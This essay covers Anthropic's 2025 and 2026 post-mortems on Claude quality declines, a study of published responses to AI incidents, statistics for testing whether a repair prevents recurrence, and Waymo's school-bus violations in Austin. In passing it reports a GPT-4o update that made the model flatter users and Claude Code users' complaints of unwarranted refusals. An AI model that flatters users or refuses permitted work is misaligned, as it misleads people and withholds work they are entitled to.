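Anthropic promised evaluations that could better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on live systems. It also promised tools for investigating users' complaints without compromising their privacy, and had already added a test for unexpected characters. These measures help the company notice faults sooner. Apart from the change to exact top-k, it announced little that would make new faults less likely.

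### The April 2026 post-mortem on Claude Code

Seven months later, Anthropic had to explain another decline, this time in Claude Code, its coding agent. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), the symptoms depended heavily on when people used the product and which features they relied on. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, 2026, traces the symptoms to three separate changes.

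| Change | In effect | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Shorter waits | Users found Claude Code less intelligent |
| Old reasoning cleared after an hour without activity | March 26 to April 10 | Faster restarts | A bug cleared it on every later turn |
| Length limits added to the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Fewer words | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

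Anthropic deliberately lowered the default effort from high to medium because Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long at the high setting that the program seemed to have frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort made the model slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks, so it knew about the loss but misjudged how much users would mind. It announced the change inside the product and made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default. After more complaints, it restored high effort and gave Opus 4.7 an even higher default.

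The second change was meant to save work when someone returned to an old session. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning as a record of why it made each edit. Anthropic's servers also keep a temporary copy of recent prompts, which makes the next request cheaper, but they discard it after a period of inactivity. Once that copy is gone, dropping the old reasoning one time makes the session cheaper to restart. A bug made Claude Code drop it on every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the most recent block. The model kept working with less and less record of its own decisions, so it repeated itself and chose odd tools. Anthropic believes these constant changes to the prompt also prevented the servers from reusing their copies, which would explain why some users reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast.

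This bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and employees' own use of the product. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to find. One ran only inside Anthropic. The other changed how the program displayed the model's thinking and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tried versions meant for the public. Like the workaround of December 2024, this change unintentionally hid a fault. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

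Anthropic added the length limits because Opus 4.7 was wordy. They restricted the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, engineers ran *ablations*, removing one line of the prompt at a time to measure its effect, on a broader set of evaluations. In one evaluation, both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 3% lower with the limits. A 3% drop in one of many evaluations may be due to chance, since detecting so small a loss reliably takes thousands of cases. But the same drop in two models makes chance less likely, and little is lost by removing a line that only saves words, so Anthropic was right to remove it at once.

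Anthropic attributes the damage to the combination of this line and other changes to the prompt. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for the update that made GPT-4o flatter users.

### What recurred, and what didn't

The technical faults from 2025 did not come back. None of the 2026 changes involved token selection or routing, and the API, through which developers use the model directly, was unaffected. Anthropic wrote that it could confirm this immediately, whereas in 2025 it needed weeks to find out what was wrong with the same systems. The better tests and tools promised in September may well have worked, although the company doesn't make that connection.

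The problems with noticing a decline did come back. In both 2025 and 2026, early complaints were hard to distinguish from ordinary grumbling, and Anthropic's evaluations failed to reproduce what users described. The company credited its users with making the 2026 diagnosis possible. It did start investigating sooner that year, looking into reports in early March, just after the first change went out. In 2025 it had opened its investigation in late August for a fault introduced on August 5. But in 2026 Claude Code still had at least one of the three problems on most days between March 4 and April 20.

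April was a recurrence if the failure class is "Anthropic makes Claude worse and learns about it from users", but not if it is the narrower "the servers choose or route something wrongly". I think the broader class is fairer for judging the September promises, because they were mostly about detection. They were also tied to the serving systems, where the 2025 faults had occurred. A quality test that runs there with its own prompt and effort setting can give a perfect result while Claude Code sends a damaged conversation to the same servers.

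The effort setting fits this account less well. No evaluation would have prevented that decision, because Anthropic had the relevant result and weighed it differently than its users did.

The new promises do cover the product. Anthropic said it would run a broad set of evaluations, separately for each model, on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and continue the ablations. It also promised a waiting period and a gradual release for changes that might make the model less capable. More employees will use exactly the public version, which addresses the problem of an internal experiment hiding the caching bug. These are medium measures on the ranking of corrective actions, and their strength depends on whether an engineer in a hurry can skip them.

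Anthropic also added guidance to the standing instructions that Claude Code reads when it works on the company's own code. Under this guidance, changes meant for one model should apply only to that model. This is a weak measure because the guidance can be ignored. A release system that rejected any new line of the prompt that didn't name a model would be stronger.

Anthropic also promised to improve the automatic code review tool. When engineers ran the tool on the faulty code from March and all the related code, it found the caching bug with Opus 4.7 but not with Opus 4.6. That is encouraging, but it is only one bug. Anthropic also didn't report how many false alarms the tool raises on sound code, which matters because a tool that flags all code would have found the bug too.

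Rajesh Jethwa, the technology chief of the consultancy Digiterre, told LeadDev that publishing the post-mortem was constructive but that it came roughly seven weeks after the first change. The delay is partly defensible, since Anthropic couldn't explain the faults before finding them and had released the last fix only three days before the post-mortem. But it had fixed the caching bug on April 10, and an explanation then would have helped customers who had spent two weeks puzzled by the assistant's forgetfulness.

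### Quality complaints since April

Complaints have continued, though they aren't confirmed faults. Maier (2026), in *Both Columns, One Vendor*, counts 35 reports by Claude Code users of unwarranted refusals in April 2026, more than in any earlier month on record. Within a week of Claude Opus 5's release on July 24, users complained that it buried its answers in explanation and rewrote large parts of a program to fix a small bug. These complaints followed new models with different habits, so a change of taste could account for some of them.

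Maier also argues that even when nothing is broken, a company can lower the quality of a model it hosts by changing settings that customers can't see. The lower effort setting of March 2026 shows that a setting can lower quality, but it supports only part of the argument because Anthropic announced the change and let users reverse it.

The title of a status notice can also mislead. Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (November 27, 2026) concerns requests that returned errors rather than worse answers, and the company deployed a fix the same morning. Users know immediately when a request fails, but they had no such immediate sign of the declines in answer quality in 2025 and the spring of 2026. Both declines took a long time to confirm, so the absence of a newer post-mortem on worse answers is only mildly reassuring.

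There is some evidence that Anthropic kept its promise about ablations. According to Huxiu's *Claude Code创始人Boris Cherny：Opus 5可连续运行数周，编程正在被解决* (2026), Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, said in a talk that his team had removed more than 80% of the system prompt for Opus 5, and that in some ablations the model did better without it. He recommended that other developers delete their custom instructions every six months and restore a constraint only where the model repeatedly fails.

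This is good advice for instructions that made up for an older model's weaknesses, but it is risky for instructions added after an incident. If deleting a line brings back a rare failure, a few hundred trial conversations may well not reveal it. The furniture shop can avoid this by recording, beside each such line, the incident it came from and the test that covers it. An engineer can then delete the line and run the test to see whether the new model still needs that line.

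### What organisations report doing after incidents

Anthropic's two post-mortems are unusual because outsiders can use them to compare the promises made after one failure with the next failure. For most AI incidents, the public record is a news story. Popchanovska and colleagues collected 9,705 incident entries from three public collections, with one article per entry, and used GPT-5-mini to extract what organisations, courts and others reportedly did in response. They then sorted these responses into the 32 types in their *AI Risk Response Taxonomy*.

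The list builds on an earlier one of 23 types that MIT researchers drew from published frameworks. Its nine additions include actions by courts and regulators, compensation, and denial, which a list of recommended safeguards would leave out.

| Collection | Entries | Entries with classified responses | Of these, with an investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | 1,200 | 1,127 | 482 (43%) |
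| AIAAIC Repository | 1,478 | 1,218 | 399 (33%) |
| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | 7,027 | 4,548 | 1,369 (30%) |

Investigation was the most common response in all three, slightly ahead of reporting the incident. Between a fifth and a quarter of the classified entries included a restriction, such as switching off a feature, and 3% to 4% included a denial. Denial is probably more common than that, because few articles cover a company's silence.

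Investigations may be prominent partly because of timing. For the AI Incident Database, the researchers used the first report linked to each incident, and in the first days an investigation is often all an organisation can announce. The researchers also gave the model only the names of the 32 types, not their definitions, so it may have counted inquiries by police or regulators alongside companies' reviews of their own systems.

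The labels are reasonably consistent. When two people labelled 300 entries without seeing the model's choices, their labels overlapped by 0.66, on a scale where 1 means identical. The model's labels overlapped more with each person's, at 0.76 and 0.81. But news articles seldom mention retraining, new tests or changes to monitoring, so the figures can't show how often companies make such repairs.

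The data also don't show whether any response worked. The researchers counted announced plans and completed actions alike, and they did not track whether similar failures returned. They say future work should link responses to outcomes, including recurrence. That would require checking which promised repairs an organisation had made, then monitoring the same system for long enough that the failure could plausibly have returned.

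## Testing whether a change prevents recurrence

After the July vouchers, the furniture shop rebuilds its chatbot so that it can state only offers that the order system has issued. The shop receives no complaints in August, which may be because the new design worked or because fewer people bought furniture that month.

It is worth checking that a corrective action was completed, but completion doesn't show that the action prevented anything. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had installed a repair on every affected car by November 17, 2025, but its cars continued to pass stopped school buses afterward.

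### What to fix before counting

To measure prevention, a developer has to count new failures and compare the count with the number the unrepaired system would have produced. The count depends on the failure class, the *exposure* (how many chances the system had to fail), the detector that finds the failures, and the period. The developer should write all four down before seeing any results, so that nobody can later redefine the failure class to exclude some of the failures.

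The table compares the shop's choices with the information that NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, requested from Waymo in the letter *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

| | Furniture shop | NHTSA's request to Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Failure class | Any commitment that no policy supports | Passing a school bus that is loading or unloading, is about to start or is just finishing, or has its stop arm out |
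| Exposure | Answers to questions the policy doesn't cover | How many times each car has met a stopped school bus |
| Detector | An employee rereads a random sample of the same size each month | How Waymo first learned of each incident |
| Period | Three months from the day every customer has the new version | Three years up to the date of the letter |

Miles would be a poor measure of exposure here because a car can drive hundreds of miles at night without meeting a school bus. For a sepsis model, the natural unit of exposure is the patient.

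### How long a clean record has to be

Suppose a chatbot shows one customer another customer's order in 4 of every 100,000 sessions. Engineers make a repair and see no leaks in the next 50,000 sessions. If the repair did nothing, the expected number of leaks is two, and the Poisson probability of seeing none is e⁻², or about 13.5%. About one useless repair in seven would therefore pass this test. After 75,000 sessions, the expected number is three, and the probability of seeing none falls to e⁻³, or about 5%.

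The same reasoning gives a general rule. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would be only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which leaves

p ≈ 3/n.

After 75,000 clean sessions, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/75,000, or 4 per 100,000. This equals the old rate, so the engineers have only just ruled out that nothing changed. They need 150,000 clean sessions to show that the rate has at least halved, and 750,000 to show a tenfold fall.

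These figures treat the old rate as known. If it was estimated from just four leaks in 100,000 sessions, the true rate may be higher or lower. If the change had no effect, the chance that all four leaks would fall in the first 100,000 of 175,000 sessions is (100/175)⁴, or 11%. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 112,000 clean sessions after the change.

Requiring zero leaks can also reject good repairs. A chatbot whose repair cut leaks by three quarters would still leak at least once in 75,000 sessions 53% of the time. A fairer test would run for 200,000 sessions and allow up to three leaks. An unrepaired chatbot would pass that test about 4% of the time, and a chatbot with this repair would pass it 86% of the time.

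The engineers also mustn't restart the count after each leak, because even a useless repair would eventually reach 75,000 clean sessions in a row, after about 480,000 sessions on average.

### Better detectors and lucky months

A successful repair can look like a failure if the company improves its monitoring at the same time. Suppose leaks fall from 100 to 50 per million sessions, while a new monitor raises the share that staff notice from 20% to 80%. Recorded leaks double, from 20 to 40. The company can avoid this by leaving the old monitor running and comparing only what that monitor finds. If it has measured the share of leaks detected before and after the change, it can also divide each count by that share.

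Two independent detectors can be used to estimate the total number of leaks, including those that both miss. Say the monitor finds 20 leaks, customers report 15, and 10 are on both lists. The monitor found 10 of the customers' 15, so it probably catches about two thirds of all leaks, which would make the total about 30. If both detectors tend to miss the same leaks, the true total is higher.

*Regression to the mean* has the opposite effect and can make a useless repair look good. Suppose a company supplies chatbots to 200 shops, and each shop can expect two failures a month. In any month, about three shops will have six or more by chance. If the company repairs only those shops' chatbots, the shops will probably have about two failures each the next month, even if the repair did nothing. The company can check for this by comparing them with unrepaired shops that had equally many failures,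 or with their own long-run baseline, excluding the month that prompted the repair.

Austin's school district police may have mistaken a low repeat rate for evidence that tickets change how people drive. *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, by the safety engineer Phil Koopman, quotes them as saying that about 98% of people ticketed for passing a stopped school bus did not get a second ticket that semester. Koopman takes this as evidence that people learn from tickets, but he also estimates that only about 1% of the area's drivers were caught at all. If tickets had no effect and drivers were caught at random, about 99% of ticketed drivers would avoid a second ticket, so the 98% figure doesn't show that tickets work, though they may well.

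### Waymo and Austin's school buses

Drivers in Texas must stay stopped while a school bus loads or unloads with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025 a Waymo drove around a stopped bus in Atlanta, and NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17. The Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) then checked its own footage and found 19 violations between August 19 and November 14, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*.

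Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the problem to an August 20 software release that changed how the system predicts what other road users will do. After stopping for a bus, a car sometimes wrongly calculated that it was in the way and drove on. Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October and installed an update between November 5 and 17. The December 10 recall covered 3,067 vehicles but required no new work because they already had the update. The update and the recall were therefore the same repair, although Koopman counts them as two failed repairs.

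In a letter to Waymo dated November 20, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), Austin ISD complained that five violations had occurred after Waymo's assurance on November 5 that the updates were in place. Waymo was still installing the updates when those violations happened, so they show that the assurance was premature, but not that the completed updates had failed.

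The later violations are better evidence. A report in the AI Incident Database describes one on December 1. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* puts the total at 24 by mid-January, and The Texas Tribune (2026) reported 25 tickets by early March. Another car passed a bus on March 25, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. Together, these reports imply at least seven violations after the update had reached every car.

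| Period | Violations in Austin | School weeks (approximate) | Per school week |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 19 to November 14, 2025 | 19 | 12.5 | 1.5 |
| November 17, 2025, to March 25, 2026 | At least 7 | 14 | 0.5 |
| March 26 to early November 2026 | No citations, according to Waymo | 20 | Below 0.15 (95% upper bound) |

School weeks matter because no buses run during the holidays. For example, the district recorded no incidents between November 17 and 30, but that period included only one school week because of Thanksgiving. An unrepaired fleet would have had a 22% chance of completing a school week without an incident.

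If the rate had stayed the same, a split at least as favourable as 19 before and 7 after would occur about 0.6% of the time, so the update probably helped. Regression to the mean is an unlikely explanation, because the district began its search after a video from Atlanta, not after a bad month in Austin. The table doesn't account for changes in the number of Waymo cars or where they drove, so the fall per encounter with a bus could be larger or smaller than the fall in the counts.

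Whether the repair succeeded depends on which class of failure is counted. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by federal accident investigators, describes a January 12 violation with a cause other than the recalled fault. The car stopped correctly and sent Waymo's remote staff a query about whether the bus's signals were on. An employee answered "No", and the car drove past. Waymo had linked only 12 citations to the recalled fault, fewer than the district's 19 violations. Koopman adds that in many of the videos the cars never visibly slowed, which doesn't fit a fault that makes a stopped or stopping car move off again.

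Whether Waymo's update prevented recurrence depends on how the class of failure is defined. The update may have completely fixed the car's wrong calculation that it was blocking the bus, but within two weeks a Waymo again passed a stopped school bus. NHTSA was right to use the broader class, passing a stopped school bus for any reason, since a child crossing the road is in the same danger whichever part of the system made the mistake.

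NHTSA hasn't yet reached a conclusion. On November 6, 2026, it replaced its first investigation with a *recall query* covering 2,895 cars to assess whether the update was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the update was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

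The weekly rate of Waymo school bus incidents may have fallen even though most of those NHTSA counted came after the software update. The August software had been in wide use for only about nine weeks before the update was complete, and NHTSA may have counted incidents for many months afterwards. If there were 20 incidents in those nine weeks and 30 in the next 30 school weeks, most would have come after the update, but the weekly rate would have more than halved. Outsiders can't calculate the real rates because NHTSA is keeping the total confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out.

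Waymo says it has received no citations since March. At the winter's rate of 0.5 a week, the chance of no citations in 20 school weeks would be about 1 in 22,000 (e⁻¹⁰), so if the statement is complete and the cars still meet as many buses, something improved again after March. But the statement is the company's own, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it.

### Cameras that Waymo didn't own

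Austin's bus drivers had not reported any of the violations. The school district discovered them by reviewing video from cameras on its buses, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The district had installed the cameras on all 519 buses in 2024 to catch human drivers.

The cameras were useful partly because their errors were independent of Waymo's. A car that misreads a bus's signals may also fail to log its own mistake. On January 12, Waymo's remote employee had confirmed that the car could go, so a monitor that relied on the employee's answer would have recorded a routine question, while the camera recorded a car passing a stop arm.

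The cameras had also been running since before the August release, so the district could use the same detector before and after the repair and look back to the first day of school. Without the footage, the public would have had to rely on Waymo's own monitoring, which found an early case on September 22 and a rise in such events in October, but Waymo didn't file its recall until December.

Other cities may have had violations that nobody recorded. NHTSA knew of one incident when it opened its investigation, but judged earlier ones likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. The Los Angeles school district told Education Week (2026) that it had no documented violations around its buses, but this is reassuring only if the district had a way to record them. Koopman suspects the problem extends to places without bus cameras.

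An AI developer can get the same independence by having someone else count the failures. For instance, the furniture shop's accountant could compare the refunds and vouchers customers claim with those the order system issued.

### Choosing a study design

A *before-and-after* comparison takes the least effort and is often the only design available after an emergency repair. It is also the easiest to get wrong, because the season, the number of users and the detector can all change at the same time as the system. Austin's figures are usable mainly because the cameras stayed the same.

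A staged release with a comparison group removes most of these problems. The developer gives the repair to a random half of users and counts failures in both halves over the same weeks, so a holiday or a better monitor affects both equally. If the repair does nothing, each new failure is equally likely to come from either half, and the chance of five in a row from the unrepaired half is 1 in 32, about 3%.

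At 1.5 violations a week across Austin, the unrepaired half of Waymo's fleet would have taken almost seven weeks to commit five violations. The shop could reasonably wait that long to test vouchers, but Waymo couldn't justify leaving a known fault in half its cars near children. It could still have learned something from the 12 days when only some cars had the update. Five violations occurred in that period, and NHTSA asked for the software version involved in each incident. If most had involved updated cars, Waymo would have had an early warning that the update might not be working.

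Replaying old failures, as OpenAI did with its long-running model, takes hours instead of weeks and puts nobody at risk. Engineers can also change the light or the position of the bus and run the case again. Replay is a good way to reject a repair that doesn't work, but engineers would not have learned from a perfect score on the autumn's cases that a remote employee could give a wrong answer in January.

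Physical tests can have the same limitation. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for four hours, and Waymo brought two cars. The district's transport director told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed.

These designs work best in sequence. A developer can replay the old cases first, then use a comparison group if the harm is mild enough to tolerate, and keep counting with the same detector after everyone has the repair.

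### Harms too rare to count

Waymo reported no collisions from the recalled fault, and the accounts of the later violations don't mention any child being hurt. Even if nobody was hit in any of the 26 violations in Austin, the 95% upper bound on the chance of hitting somebody would be about 11% per violation. That is far too high to reassure a parent, and nobody should wait for more violations to lower it.

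When severe harms are this rare, developers have to count *precursors*, the more frequent events that come before the harm. Here the precursors are the violations themselves, and some are more informative than others. The Independent cites a review of 22 of the Austin videos that found children visible in seven. Investigators should count violations with children visible separately, and do the same for those in which the car never slowed down. Otherwise, an update that stopped only the slow, cautious passes could halve the total and leave most of the danger.

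Developers also have to test the safeguard. Waymo could mix recorded clips of stopped buses into its remote employees' ordinary work, without telling them which requests were tests. If they answered 300 in a row correctly, the 3/n rule would put their error rate below 1%. But if the cars sent 50 requests about stopped buses a week, a 1% error rate would still produce a wrong answer every two weeks on average. If Waymo required a second employee to agree, it could test that check by planting wrong first answers and counting how often the second employee catches them.

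The strongest action is to remove exposure to the hazard until the evidence is good enough. Austin ISD asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and refused, with a serious argument. It says its cars have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do, and some of its passengers would have switched to cars driven by people. Koopman suggests narrower limits that would have kept most of the service running, such as avoiding scheduled bus stops at the times when children use them, or treating every stopped school bus as if it were loading.

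At the autumn's rate of 1.5 violations a week, two school weeks without a violation would have been enough to show that the update had changed something. But showing that Austin could expect fewer than one violation per school year would have taken three school years without one. Waymo couldn't have waited that long to resume normal service, so the case for lifting a restriction would have had to rest mainly on replays, tests of the remote staff and the bus cameras.
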